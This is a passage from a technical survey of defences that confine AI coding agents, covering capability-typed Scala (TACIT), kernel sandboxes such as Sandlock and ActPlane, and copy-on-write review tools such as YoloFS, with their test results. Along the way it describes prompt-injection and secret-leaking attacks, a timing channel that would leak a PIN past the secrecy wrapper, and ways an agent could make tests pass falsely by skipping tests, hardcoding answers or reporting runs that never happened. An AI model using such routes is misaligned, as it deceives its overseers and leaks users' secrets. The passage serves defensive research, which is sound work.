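requestFileSystem("/home/ana/game") {
  find("/home/ana/game", "*.o").foreach(path => access(path).delete())
}
```

`requestFileSystem` gives the code in braces a capability for one directory and everything under it. At run time, the library rejects any path outside that directory. The capability expires at the closing brace, and the compiler rejects code that could use it afterwards. In one test, an agent tried to return a list of file objects for later use, and the compiler rejected the program because the list's type referred to a capability that would no longer be valid. The script names the directory in its own request, so something else must still decide whether to grant it, but a directory name is far easier to check than a program.

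Secret files need more than this, because a script may have a good reason to read a key and none to reveal it. TACIT returns the contents of such files in a wrapper called `Classified`. A script can't unwrap it. It can only pass a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the contents and wraps the result again, and `map` accepts only pure functions. One agent wrote this:

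```
githubKey.map { key => println(s"GitHub API Key: $key") }
```

A function that prints the key has the output capability in its capture set, so the compiler rejects the program, but it accepts a function that strips spaces from the key. If the script prints the wrapper, the agent receives `Classified(****)` and the user's terminal shows the real text. When a task requires understanding a secret document, the script can send the wrapper to a trusted model, such as one on the user's own computer, and the answer comes back wrapped.

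Secrecy is a hyperproperty, so the wrapper, like a monitor, enforces a stricter property. But this is much less restrictive than "no network use after reading the key", because the plain text never enters the agent's conversation and the agent can keep querying its model. Odersky and colleagues point out that CaMeL's records are lost once a value enters the conversation as ordinary language.

### Safe mode and what it trusts

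Ordinary Scala has ways around its own type system, which experienced programmers sometimes need. TACIT compiles agents' code in a "safe mode" with six restrictions:

1. Code can't convert a value to another type without a check.
2. Code can't use the library module for bypassing capture checking.
3. Code can't carry annotations that switch off the compiler's checks.
4. Code can't use reflection at run time.
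5. The compiler must track capabilities, changes to stored data and values that may be missing.
6. Code can use global objects and functions only if their own implementation is safe.

The first four stop a program from evading the compiler's tracking of capabilities, the fifth puts every capability into the types, and the sixth blocks library functions that act on the machine without declaring it. Runtime errors are another means of escape, as in pysandbox. Scala can't rule them out in advance because any program may run out of memory, so TACIT catches them and turns them into ordinary values, which the `Classified` wrapper can hold.

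The guarantee depends on the Scala compiler, the runtime that executes the compiled code, TACIT's library and, if one is used, the trusted model. It does not depend on the cloud model that writes the code, which Odersky and colleagues assume may cooperate fully with an attacker. Programmers can also mark a library module as safe by hand, for example one that stores earlier results in a hidden table, and the compiler accepts this without checking it. Researchers have published computer-checked proofs for the basic type system of capture checking, but have yet to publish the argument that safe mode as a whole provides its intended guarantees.

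TACIT deliberately leaves some channels open, including timing. A pure function can compute for a long time if a secret number is below 5,000 and finish at once otherwise, and an agent that measures the delay learns one bit. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so 14 such calls with suitable thresholds would reveal it.

### What the experiments found

For the main safety test, Odersky and colleagues built a small Scala project with a directory of secrets, including API keys and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 injected attacks, some of which included Scala code for reading the secrets. They added 11 requests in which the user tried to obtain secrets, posing as someone with authority in six of them. They ran all 131 trials both with and without the `Classified` wrapper. The table gives the share of trials in which no secret reached the agent's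 output.

| Model | Trials | With wrapper | Without wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 injections | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |

The wrapper made the largest difference for the weaker model and for malicious users. Without it, Claude resisted every injection and gave in to only two of the malicious requests. The design predicts the perfect scores with the wrapper, and 262 trials add little to the compiler's guarantee. A leak would have to exploit a compiler flaw or timing, but the attacks tried to persuade the model, and Odersky and colleagues don't describe any that used either route. The test does show that the wrapper doesn't hinder ordinary work. Claude completed 99.2% of the 120 ordinary tasks with it and 83.3% without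 it, and MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Claude's low score without the wrapper may be an artefact, partly because it often ran out of time.

They also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection with four domains, and compared it with the published results for CaMeL. Each system let through one attack in 1,926 trials over two models. TACIT's one failure was a hotel review that the agent quoted to the user, which the test counted as a success for the attacker because it mentioned the attacker's hotel. The systems differed more in how many of the users' tasks they completed:

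| Domain | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini-high | TACIT, o4-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Odersky and colleagues call these results comparable. But with OpenAI's o4-mini-high, TACIT trailed CaMeL by 28.5 percentage points on office tasks and 21 on Slack, a large deficit for a defence that blocked no more attacks. CaMeL's near-total failure on travel tasks with Gemini shows that the outcome can depend heavily on how well a model works with a particular system.

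Writing Scala did little harm to agents' performance on ordinary tasks without attacks. In simulated customer service (τ²-bench), three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher with typed Scala functions than with ordinary tool calls, and at most 7.93% of the programs had to be retried after an error. On 300 real software bugs (SWE-bench Lite), MiniMax fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with its usual tools, a difference of five bugs that could easily be chance. Customer service suits TACIT well because every action is a predefined function. Fixing bugs is closer to what coding agents do, and in that test the agent could also use shell operations.

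### What it costs

Someone has to write those functions. TACIT's shared library has about 1,000 lines, and the wrappers for each of two customer-service domains add a few hundred more. Odersky and colleagues note that the wrappers are about as long as the tool descriptions they replace. But software projects use hundreds of libraries, and wrapping one can be awkward. To let Monty programs use Beautiful Soup, a Python library for reading web pages, Pydantic wrote a new class that imitates parts of the original and rebuilds the library's object on each call. A web browser has to stay open between calls, so the host keeps the real pages in a table and gives the program objects with numbers that refer to them. Pydantic calls this approach "uglier than it should be". A mistake in a wrapper also matters more than a mistake in the agent's code, because the wrapper can do things that the agent's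 code can't do on its own.

An agent that works on existing software must also run programs in other languages, which neither Monty nor the Scala compiler can check. TACIT therefore has a capability for starting programs from a list. The example in its documentation requests `pip` and `python`. A script with that permission and a writable directory can write a Python program and start it with all the user's ambient authority, including access to the secret files. The types record that the script may start `python`, but not what the Python program does. Similarly, `make clean` needs only permission to start `make`, and in Ana's project it would still delete her home directory.

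Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is then only as strong as the list. They recommend listing only specific safe commands, such as `git diff` or `sbt`, Scala's build tool, and adding a sandbox where security is critical. But sbt, like make, follows build instructions from the project, which an agent may be able to edit. The language therefore sets exact limits on what the agent's own code can do but hardly any on outside programs, so the approach works best for tasks that need few of them, such as handling email or bookings.

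A capability-safe language can prevent some leaks that an ordinary sandbox allows. An agent may legitimately read a confidential contract and contact its model's provider, and a sandbox that permits both can't stop the agent from sending the contract's text to the provider. Odersky and colleagues can forbid this because their types track that text.

Even when a program runs no outside programs, capabilities limit what it can do but don't ensure that it does what it should. The program that deletes Ana's compiled files holds a capability for the entire project directory. If the agent had written `*.c` instead of `*.o`, the compiler would have accepted the program, and running it would have deleted her source code. A harness could provide an object that can only delete files ending in `.o`, just as `out` can only append, but someone would have to derive that limit from the request, as with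 a rule for SaSh. And a script that holds only `out` can still append that all tests passed when it never ran them.

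## The case for rules at the operating-system boundary

The outside programs that TACIT's types leave unchecked still need system calls to affect anything beyond their own memory, whatever language they are written in. The kernel can refuse those calls, so supporters of this approach want to write the specification in terms of them. One rule then covers all four ways of deleting `notes.txt`, and nobody has to read the Makefile, the script it calls or the compiled program that script calls.

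On Linux, a process passes its restrictions to every process it starts, and none of them can lift those restrictions. When `make` starts a shell and the shell starts `rm`, the same rules apply to all three. Suppose Ana's project is in `/home/ana/game`, and the rules let commands read her whole home directory but write only inside the project. If `make clean` runs `rm -rf /home/ana/`, the kernel blocks every deletion outside the project, so her photographs survive. But `rm` still empties `game`, including the source code, because the rules don't distinguish source code from compiled files.

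### What each mechanism can express

Seccomp is a Linux feature that lets a process attach a small filter program to itself and its descendants. At each system call, the kernel runs the filter, which receives the number of the call and its arguments. On an ordinary PC, `rm notes.txt` leads to a call like this:

```
unlinkat(-100, 0x55d0c8a012a0, 0)
```

The call `unlinkat` has the number 263, -100 stands for the current directory, and 0 means no special options. The middle argument is the address in the program's memory where the name `notes.txt` is stored, and a filter can't follow that address to read the name. A filter can therefore forbid all deletions, but it can't forbid only the deletion of `notes.txt`. It can also stop a program from creating any internet connection, because the type of connection is a plain number, but it can't allow one host and forbid another, because the program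 passes the host's network address in memory too.

Some earlier tools read a file name from a program's memory and approved it, but another thread could change the name before the kernel read it again. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) credits Tal Garfinkel with cataloguing such races in 2003. To avoid them, the kernel's developers limited seccomp filters to judging a system call's arguments themselves, not the memory they point to, as the Linux kernel documentation explains in *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*. The documentation also warns that "system call filtering isn't a sandbox" and leaves rules about logical behaviour and information flow to other mechanisms.

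Landlock, a newer part of Linux, adds rules that can name files. A process first lists the kinds of access it will give up, such as reading, writing, creating or deleting files, and then grants some of them back for particular directories and everything below them. The kernel follows symbolic links before it checks access, so a link inside the project gives no access to its target. Landlock's network rules are coarser. An example in the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* allows connections to any host on port 443, which secure websites use.

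On a Mac, the equivalent is a sandbox built into macOS, often called Seatbelt. A profile contains rules that allow or deny named operations, and later rules override earlier ones:

```
(deny file-write*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/game"))
(deny file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/game/tests"))
```

Landlock can't express the last line as directly, because its rules only grant access. To protect `tests`, a harness would have to grant write access to each of the project's other directories, and commands then couldn't create files at the project's top level. Seatbelt's network rules can name a port, but they can only distinguish the local machine from all other hosts. Apple has deprecated the command for applying custom profiles, although it still works.

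The most flexible mechanism is eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into the Linux kernel and attach them to chosen points, called hooks. Some hooks are at points where the kernel checks whether its security modules permit an operation. According to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM*, a program on such a hook returns 0 to allow the operation and an error code to refuse it. If an administrator attaches the program to only one group of processes, 0 means refuse. Unlike a seccomp filter, the program can examine the file that the kernel is about to open. It can also store information between events, so a rule can depend on what happened earlier. Any user can restrict their own programs with seccomp or Landlock, but these eBPF programs are for privileged users, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs*.

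### Sandlock: one policy, enforced in different places

No single mechanism covers the policy that a harness would want for an ordinary task, so Sandlock, a sandbox that needs no administrator rights, divides the policy among several. Wang and Zheng designed it to enforce each rule at the earliest point where a sound decision is possible. If Sandlock can decide a rule before the program starts, it translates the rule into Landlock or seccomp, and the kernel enforces it alone. If the decision depends on a value that appears only during the run, the kernel pauses the system call and hands it to a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide without a race condition, Sandlock refuses the operation.

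A policy might let a command write to `build/` and connect only to `pypi.org`, the main source of Python packages. Sandlock turns the `build/` rule into a Landlock rule and gives the `pypi.org` rule to the supervisor, which looks up the host's addresses once, before the command starts, and allows only those. When the program asks to connect, the supervisor copies the address out of the program's memory and checks the copy. It then uses that copy to make the connection itself, through a duplicate of the program's socket (its end of the connection). The kernel never reads the program's memory again, so changing the address there after it has been copied has no effect. A rule for all of `*.example.com` isn't possible, because Sandlock would have no fixed list of addresses to check.

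A policy can also restrict web requests by method, host and path, for example to allow downloads but not uploads. Sandlock then sends the traffic through a local proxy that reads each request. For encrypted traffic, this works only if the program accepts the sandbox's certificate authority. Otherwise, Sandlock can only control which addresses the program connects to.

Starting a program is harder to supervise because the supervisor can't do it on the calling program's behalf, and the kernel has to read the arguments from memory itself. Sandlock therefore freezes every thread and process that could alter that memory until the check is over. If the machine doesn't permit freezing, Sandlock blocks the program from starting. It also won't run on Linux versions before 6.12, where it would have to drop some of its rules without notifying the user.

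The harness can supply a function that evaluates these events as they happen. The function might check the arguments for the word `curl`, but Wang and Zheng warn against treating this check as a barrier, since anyone can rename a program or write another that does the same thing. A rule about program names has the same weakness as a text filter, even if the kernel checks the names. Wang and Zheng recommend using names as a signal to change the rules that do work as barriers. For example, installing packages requires the network, but running the tests afterwards may not, so the function can remove network access for the rest of the run when the test program starts.

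Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as trying to read a file outside the permitted directories or connect to a host that isn't on the list, and Sandlock behaved as the policy required in all of them. The checks show that the parts work, but not whether they would resist a determined attacker. The speed measurements are more informative. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same command. Supervising network traffic increased the time for a short message and its reply from 20 to 55 microseconds, but a query to a language model takes thousands of times longer than that. The build and test programs `make`, `node` and `pytest` ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories.

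### ActPlane: rules about order and data flow

Most of Sandlock's rules concern one call at a time. "Run the tests before you commit" concerns the order of several. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, use eBPF to enforce rules of this kind. (Yusheng Zheng is also one of Sandlock's two authors.) A rule in ActPlane's language might look like this:

```
source AGENT = exec "codex"
rule tests-first:
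  block exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
    since write "**/*.py"
    because "Python files changed. Run pytest first."
```

The first line gives a label to Codex, and every process that Codex starts inherits it. When a labelled process tries to run `git commit`, the kernel allows it only if `pytest` has finished without an error since the last change to a Python file. ActPlane doesn't need the full history to check this, because it records that the condition holds when `pytest` succeeds and cancels the record when a labelled process writes to a `.py` file. The rule is one of Schneider's security automata, with a commit as the forbidden step.

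Labels also follow data. A process that reads `.env` acquires the file's label, as does any file that process then writes and any process that later reads that file. A rule can therefore block network connections by any process with the `.env` label, even if one script read the file and another tries to connect an hour later. Each object's labels fit in 64 bits, and passing them on takes a single operation that combines two sets of bits.

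ActPlane can respond to a violation by refusing the operation, ending the process or only notifying the agent. Each response includes the text after `because`. The agent can add rules while it works, but it can't remove or weaken those in force before it started.

To test ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from the instruction files of real projects and had an agent write five sequences of actions for each. Two sequences followed the rule and three broke it, either openly, through a script written earlier, or inside a file that looked harmless. Another agent then continued from each sequence. The researchers counted a violation as correctly handled if this agent went back to following the rule, and they counted a compliant sequence as correctly handled if nothing wrongly interfered with it. They compared ActPlane with a language model that judged each tool call, with text patterns,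 and with FIDES, which tracks the flow of data between tool calls.

| System | Violations handled correctly, of 114 | Obedient sequences handled correctly, of 76 | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

The three systems that check tool calls detected 34% to 40% of the violations and almost none of the hidden ones. They achieved little, because a system that did nothing would score 40% by handling every sequence that obeyed the rules correctly. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations because it watches the kernel instead of the tool call.

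ActPlane's lead also depends heavily on the explanations. Without them, it detected almost as many violations (75.4%), but the agent returned to compliance in only 31.4% of those cases, compared with 97.7% when it received the reason. An agent that gets only "operation not permitted" often cannot work out what to do instead. The 75.8% therefore measures how well ActPlane steers a cooperative agent, not the share of attacks that the kernel stops. ActPlane also interfered with 18 of the 76 obedient sequences, 17 of them because a language model had translated the rule too broadly. The test was Zheng and colleagues' own, and a language model judged the outcomes, though a repeat with another model gave a similar result (77.4%).

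ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's actions by 1.9% and a compilation of the Linux kernel by 6.5%, both with 32 rules. With 100 rules, the slowdown was at most 8.4%. None of the rules fired during these measurements, so they include the slowdown from checking rules but not from intervening.

### ClawLess: from a formal model to system calls

Someone who writes dozens of rules can easily write two that conflict. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a formal model in which a solver can find such mistakes. The model contains entities (files, processes, network connections and devices) and three scopes (scripts in a sandbox, the agent, and the monitor that supervises both). For each entity, a scope may have any of five permissions: read, write, append, refer to the entity without seeing its contents, and "no execute", which is really a prohibition.

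General policies are statements about these permissions. For example, a sandboxed script may never have a permission that the agent lacks, and the agent may never have one that the monitor lacks. Another policy lets the agent refer to a password file but not read it. If a developer's settings break a policy, for instance by letting the agent run a downloaded script outside the sandbox, the solver Z3 reports the violation before anything runs. Policies can also depend on what the agent has already done. One forbids the agent from writing to an outgoing connection after it has read a sensitive file, which is Schneider's "send nothing after reading" in another notation.

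A compiler then translates permissions into system calls, and the translation isn't one to one. A program can read a file through `read`, through `mmap`, which makes the file's contents appear in the program's memory, or through `sendfile`, which copies from a file straight to another file or a connection. Restricting only `read` would leave the file unprotected. Because `sendfile` both reads and writes, ClawLess requires permission to read the source and permission to write to the destination. The system-call interface changes slowly, which Lu and colleagues argue makes a complete mapping feasible.

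The solver's guarantee covers the settings but not the mapping, which people write, and an omission in the mapping would undermine a policy that the solver had approved. Lu and colleagues attach their example program to a tracepoint, a hook meant for observing calls, and don't explain how a failed check then stops the call. They also report no experiments, so ClawLess is best read as an untested design for connecting formal policies to the kernel.

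### What people mean and what the kernel can check

Zheng and colleagues also studied what developers ask of their agents. They collected the instruction files of 64 popular projects and, with language models doing most of the labelling, found 1,361 statements that require, forbid or set conditions on an action. They then sorted these by what a checker would need:

| What a checker needs | Share | Example |
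|---|---|---|
| Judgement of meaning | 17% | explain your reasoning before making changes |
| Contents of a file | 38% | prefer one kind of variable declaration |
| One event | 29% | never push to the main branch |
| Several events | 16% | run all tests before committing |

Rules on system events could cover the last two groups, which contain 607 statements, or 45%. But most of these statements don't name the commands or files they concern. For example, a rule can enforce "Run the full test suite" only once someone has identified the command that runs it. The study's figures imply that only about 80 of the 1,361 statements, or 6%, are both coverable by such rules and explicit enough to translate without more information about the project or the task.

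The kernel's information also describes actions in different terms from the ones people use. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a proposed standard for controlling agents, points out that a kernel monitor receives calls such as `connect` and `write`, but not "send email" or "query database", and has no access to the user's request.

The operating-system rule closest to the instruction "keep the tests intact" forbids the agent to write, create or delete anything under `tests/`. This would stop an agent from adding a test for the bug it was asked to fix, or from updating the tests after renaming a function they call. It would also block legitimate updates to expected results, which some test programs store next to the tests.

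At the same time, the rule would let an agent change a settings file outside `tests/` so that the test program skips half the tests, or change the code under test so that it recognises the tests' inputs and returns the expected answers. Either change would leave every file in `tests/` as it was, but passing the tests would no longer show that the code works. Go projects normally keep tests in the same directories as the code, in files whose names end in `_test.go`. ActPlane can match such names, but a Landlock rule for a directory can't.

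The closest operating-system rule to "do not leak customer data" is that nothing may use the network after reading the customer files. Like the same rule for a secret key, this would block harmless downloads and cut the agent off from a model on a provider's servers. Exempting the harness would keep the agent running, but the harness's next query to the model would then send the customer record off the machine.

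The rule also protects customer data only in the files it names, but a customer's address may turn up in a log or an error message. Many companies keep customer data in a database, which a program reaches through a connection. The kernel can label everything that arrives through that connection as customer data, including a list of products, or it can label nothing and leave the customer table unprotected. A list of permitted hosts has a similar defect, because it limits where data goes but not which data is sent.

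Even a record of every byte wouldn't settle what counts as a leak. Sending a customer her own invoice isn't a leak, but sending it to somebody else is. A count of customers per country may be harmless for France but identify the only customer in Monaco. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that words such as "sensitive" depend on context in a way that formal policy languages can't express.

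One possible rule is that an agent may access only what its task needs. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to organise a project's experimental results and write a summary. A harness might let the agent only read and write in `results/` and create `summary.md`. It would then block the project's own script for drawing charts if that script is in another directory, or a results file that is on another disk. The agent does not learn that it needs these files until it is doing the work.

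Inside `results/`, the rule allows too much, because an agent that can organise the measurements can also delete them. The agent has to move files to organise them, and Landlock treats moving a file out of a directory and deleting it as the same kind of access.

Zhao and colleagues propose replacing the interface instead of improving the rules. In their operating system, AgenticOS, an agent has no general system calls for opening files or starting programs. Before starting, the agent submits a list of the inputs, outputs and kinds of action its task requires, and the system creates only the corresponding functions, such as one for uploading a finished document. This brings the checks closer to the user's words. But somebody has to write each function, as with TACIT's wrappers, and the list still has to be correct before the work begins.

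Zheng and colleagues measured how well language models can derive rules from requests, using the 361 office and administration tasks in OpenAgentSafety. These tasks push an agent toward something harmful, such as revealing passwords or altering financial records. For each task, a language model wrote rules for ActPlane from the description alone. The agent did harm in 106 tasks without the rules, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74%) when the rules were in place. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it, because the rules matched something harmless.

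The 28 misses fall into the same categories as the gaps above. In some, the harm was in the text of a message or a file. In others, it happened inside a separate service where ActPlane had no hooks, for example as a change to a database. The dangers were also more or less written into the task descriptions, so rules derived from everyday requests may do worse.

### A coarse rule that always holds

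Defenders of system-call rules accept much of this. Errico recommends kernel monitoring as a backstop behind checks that have more context, but says it can't meet his standard by itself. Defenders argue that a coarse rule that always holds is better than a more precise one that sometimes fails.

The difference between a classifier and a kernel rule matters most when somebody is trying to get past it. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to leak data. At that rate, an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. If the kernel denies every process access to the directory with the user's private keys, every attempt to read them fails, whether it comes from `cat`, a Python script or a compiled program that nobody has read. The rule also blocks almost no legitimate work, because few coding tasks require a program to read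 those keys.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* names three further advantages. People can trace a refusal to a stated rule. They can check the rules and the mechanism against a specification instead of relying on tests with known attacks. And when they tighten the rules by shortening the list of permitted actions, everything previously excluded stays excluded. Language models offer no such assurance, since new training or a reworded instruction can bring back a mistake that an earlier version had stopped making.

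The rules hold only if the kernel works correctly, and Sandlock's guarantees explicitly exclude kernel flaws. When one machine runs hostile code from many customers, Wang and Zheng instead recommend a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The rules also apply only to processes inside the sandbox. If the agent asks a database server outside the sandbox to delete a table, the server makes the system calls under its own permissions.

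A harness can narrow the gap by dividing the work so that coarse rules fit it better. Sandlock can run a task as several programs joined by pipes, each with its own rules. For a report on customers that must not leak their data, one program could read the records without network access and pass the number of customers per country to another program, which has network access but can't open the records. Each rule is simple enough for the kernel to enforce, and together they come much closer to what the user meant than a ban on all connections. The kernel still doesn't check what goes through the pipe, so if the first program passes on names instead of numbers, the second can send them out. The division also has to suit the task, which Sandlock can't prove.

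For `make clean`, dividing the work wouldn't help, because the same `rm` that should delete `main.o` must not delete `main.c` in the same directory. An ActPlane rule could limit deletions to `.o` files, but as with SaSh and TACIT, someone would have to derive that rule from the request. Sandlock can optionally capture a command's file changes in a separate layer, so the harness can inspect what `rm` deleted before deciding whether to make the deletions permanent.

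## The case for running code on a copy and inspecting the changes

Sandlock applies its rules to each system call as it arrives, whereas its optional layer for file changes holds the changes back so that a harness can check them after the command has finished. Supporters of this approach run the command where its effects are reversible, rather than trying to predict them, then keep or discard the result after comparing it with the specification.

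For `make clean` in the small project with three object files, the harness would get a list like this:

```
main.o (deleted)
display.o (deleted)
files.o (deleted)
```

In Ana's project, the list would include her whole home directory. Either list is easy to judge without reading the Makefile or anything it calls. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the harness only has to record what one finished run did.

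The list also helps with two problems that other approaches couldn't solve. After the run, a harness can check whether the object files are gone and discard the run if they aren't, which enforces a requirement that a monitor can't. A complete list of file changes also shows whether an unknown command changed any files, whereas SaSh has to assume that it changed nothing.

### Copy-on-write

Copying the whole disk before every command would take far too long. Copy-on-write shares the original files with the copy until a program changes one, then copies only that file. OverlayFS, which is part of Linux, does this by showing programs two directories as one. The lower directory holds the original files, and the upper directory starts empty.

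When a program reads a file, OverlayFS uses the version in the upper directory if there is one, and the original otherwise. When a program opens an original for writing, OverlayFS first copies it to the upper directory, and the program changes the copy. When a program deletes an original, OverlayFS hides it from the combined view by putting a marker called a whiteout in the upper directory. If a program replaces a directory with a new one of the same name, OverlayFS marks the new directory as opaque and, according to the Linux kernel documentation, ignores the original.

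After `make clean`, the upper directory holds only three whiteouts. A harness can therefore list the changes by reading that directory. It accepts the run by making the same changes to the original files, or discards it by deleting the upper directory.

### One command through `try`

Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, describe `try`, a Linux tool that runs any other command this way and needs no administrator rights. One of their examples is a script, `delete.sh`, that a language model might write to clean up the directory it is in:

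```
rm -fr "$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"/*
```

This is the Steam updater's mistake in a single line, and starting it with `sh delete.sh` produces `rm -fr /*`. If the user types `try sh delete.sh` instead, the following happens:

1. `try` creates a temporary directory and sets up an overlay with the machine's real files underneath.
2. It starts the script in a namespace, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own view of the system. In this view, `/` means the overlay, so even absolute paths lead there.
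3. `rm` deletes everything it can, and the overlay records the deletions in the temporary directory.
4. `try` reads the temporary directory, prints the changes and asks what to do with them.

The output looks like this:

```
/home (deleted)
/etc (deleted)
...
Apply these changes? [y/i/N]
```

After the command runs, the user can apply all the changes, inspect them one by one or discard them all. The user can therefore judge the command by its effects rather than its text. If the user accepts, `try` applies the recorded changes without running the command again.

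Other options make `try` useful to a harness. The `-n` option always discards the changes, so a harness can do a dry run of any command. `try` can also store one command's changes under a name and run the next command on top of them, so an agent could compile a program and test it before any changes reach the real files. Further options hide chosen paths from the command or cut off its network access.

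Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` to protect against accidents, not against malicious programs that detect it and try to evade it. In the project's README, *Do, or do not. There is no try*, the developers call it "a prototype and not a full sandbox" and advise against using it for commands the user doesn't already trust.

### Which command made the change

A single list of changes for a whole script doesn't show which line caused the damage. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) solves this by stacking one overlay on another. Each command in the script writes to the top layer. When a command finishes, the tool attributes the changes in that layer to it, moves them to the layer below, and empties the top layer for the next command.

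In the ShellVis example, a user writes a loop to sort photographs into folders by year, using `mv $f $year`. There is no folder called `2022`, so `mv` renames the first photograph from that year to `2022` and then overwrites it with the next one. A list of changes for the whole script would show only that some photographs had disappeared and a few files named after years had appeared. ShellVis shows which `mv` overwrote a photograph and in which iteration of the loop. The user adds a `mkdir` before the `mv`, and ShellVis runs the script again from the original files.

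If two commands write files at the same time, ShellVis may attribute a change to the wrong one. The prototype runs on macOS, which has no namespaces, so a script that uses an absolute path changes the real file. Horowitz and Heer tried it with seven people who had one to 20 years of shell experience. All of them found the protection helpful, but the tasks were simple and designed to suit the tool.

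### YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem for agents. A filesystem is the part of an operating system that stores and finds files. YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the machine's ordinary filesystem, and it covers the whole disk, including files outside the project. Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI can run every shell command through it.

YoloFS stages changes, holding them separately until the user commits or discards them, which the agent cannot do. OverlayFS would be a simpler basis, but its upper directory mirrors the original directories, so renaming a 10-gigabyte video means copying all 10 gigabytes. YoloFS instead stores the contents of changed files as numbered files in one flat directory and keeps a map in memory from paths to contents. Each path in the map points to a numbered file, an original file (possibly one that has been renamed) or nothing,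 so renaming the video changes only the map.

YoloFS also writes each change to a journal and by default adds a marker, called a snapshot, after each command. Suppose an agent edits `main.c` and then runs a `make clean` that deletes `notes.txt` as well as an object file. In simplified form, the journal reads:

```
stage     main.c
snapshot  1
delete    main.o
delete    notes.txt
snapshot  2
```

The records between two markers belong to one command, so YoloFS can report to the agent what `make clean` changed. If the agent thinks the second deletion is wrong, it can travel back to snapshot 1. YoloFS then rebuilds the map from the records before that snapshot's marker, which restores both files and keeps the edit to `main.c`. It adds a marker for the move and removes nothing from the journal, so the user can still review the deletions that the agent undid, and the agent can return to snapshot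 2 if going back was a mistake. If the agent edits `main.c` again after a snapshot, YoloFS saves a new numbered file and keeps the old one.

File operations use only the current map, so they don't slow down as snapshots accumulate. OverlayFS needs a new layer for each snapshot, and it failed at about 50 snapshots in tests by Zhong and colleagues. They also replayed a series of Linux kernel changes, rebuilding after each one. YoloFS was as fast as Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem, except that it took an extra 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files.

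Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS also has rules for paths. A rule can allow access, forbid it, permit only reading, or require the user's approval, either for any access or only for writing. A path without its own rule takes the rule of the nearest directory above it that has one. When a command needs approval, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses access.

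Zhong and colleagues call this progressive permission, because the user can refine the rules while the agent works. Landlock instead requires a harness to choose its rules before the command starts. Questions about files are also easier to answer than questions about commands. If a malicious package tries to read a private key during a build, the user has to decide whether to allow access to `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, rather than whether to allow `cargo build`, an ordinary command for compiling Rust programs.

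### What agents noticed

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command does hidden damage. For example, a program meant to check code for mistakes deletes source files. The harmful code was visible in a single script in three tasks, hidden behind a Makefile or a longer chain of scripts in five, and hidden inside a compiled program in three. The projects had 10 to 41 lines of code, and the agent was not told to look for damage.

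Without YoloFS, Claude Code and Copilot each did the damage in ten tasks and asked the user in one. Codex asked the user every time, but only for permission to run the command outside its sandbox, without mentioning the damage. With YoloFS, Claude Code received a list of file changes after each command. In eight tasks, it noticed the damage and returned the files to an earlier state on its own. For instance, after the code checker deleted two files, Claude Code remarked that this was unusual for such a tool.

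It accepted the damage in the other three tasks, although the list showed it correctly each time:

- A deployment script copied the source code to another directory and then deleted `src/`. The agent noted the deletion but considered it a normal part of deployment.
- An installation script overwrote two settings files with default values, which the agent thought was to be expected when installing software.
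- A program for repairing settings reset two files. The agent read both and took the new contents for repairs.

In each case, the damage was consistent with the command's purpose. Whether the deployment should have kept `src/` depends on what the user wanted, which a list of changes doesn't show. By design, YoloFS had not yet touched the real files, so the user could still reject the changes in all 11 tasks. The agent's eight corrections are more interesting, but Zhong and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves, and the projects were so small that one missing file stands out, whereas a real build can change thousands of files.

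They also measured interruptions on 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file, inside or outside the project:

| Harness | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's interruptions and did as well as Codex, which avoids questions by letting commands write freely inside the project. Zhong and colleagues counted only the questions that held up the agent, so the 0.4 figure leaves out the user's review of changes at the end. A program answered every question with "allow", so the test doesn't show whether people would make better decisions.

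### Branches, clones and rewinding

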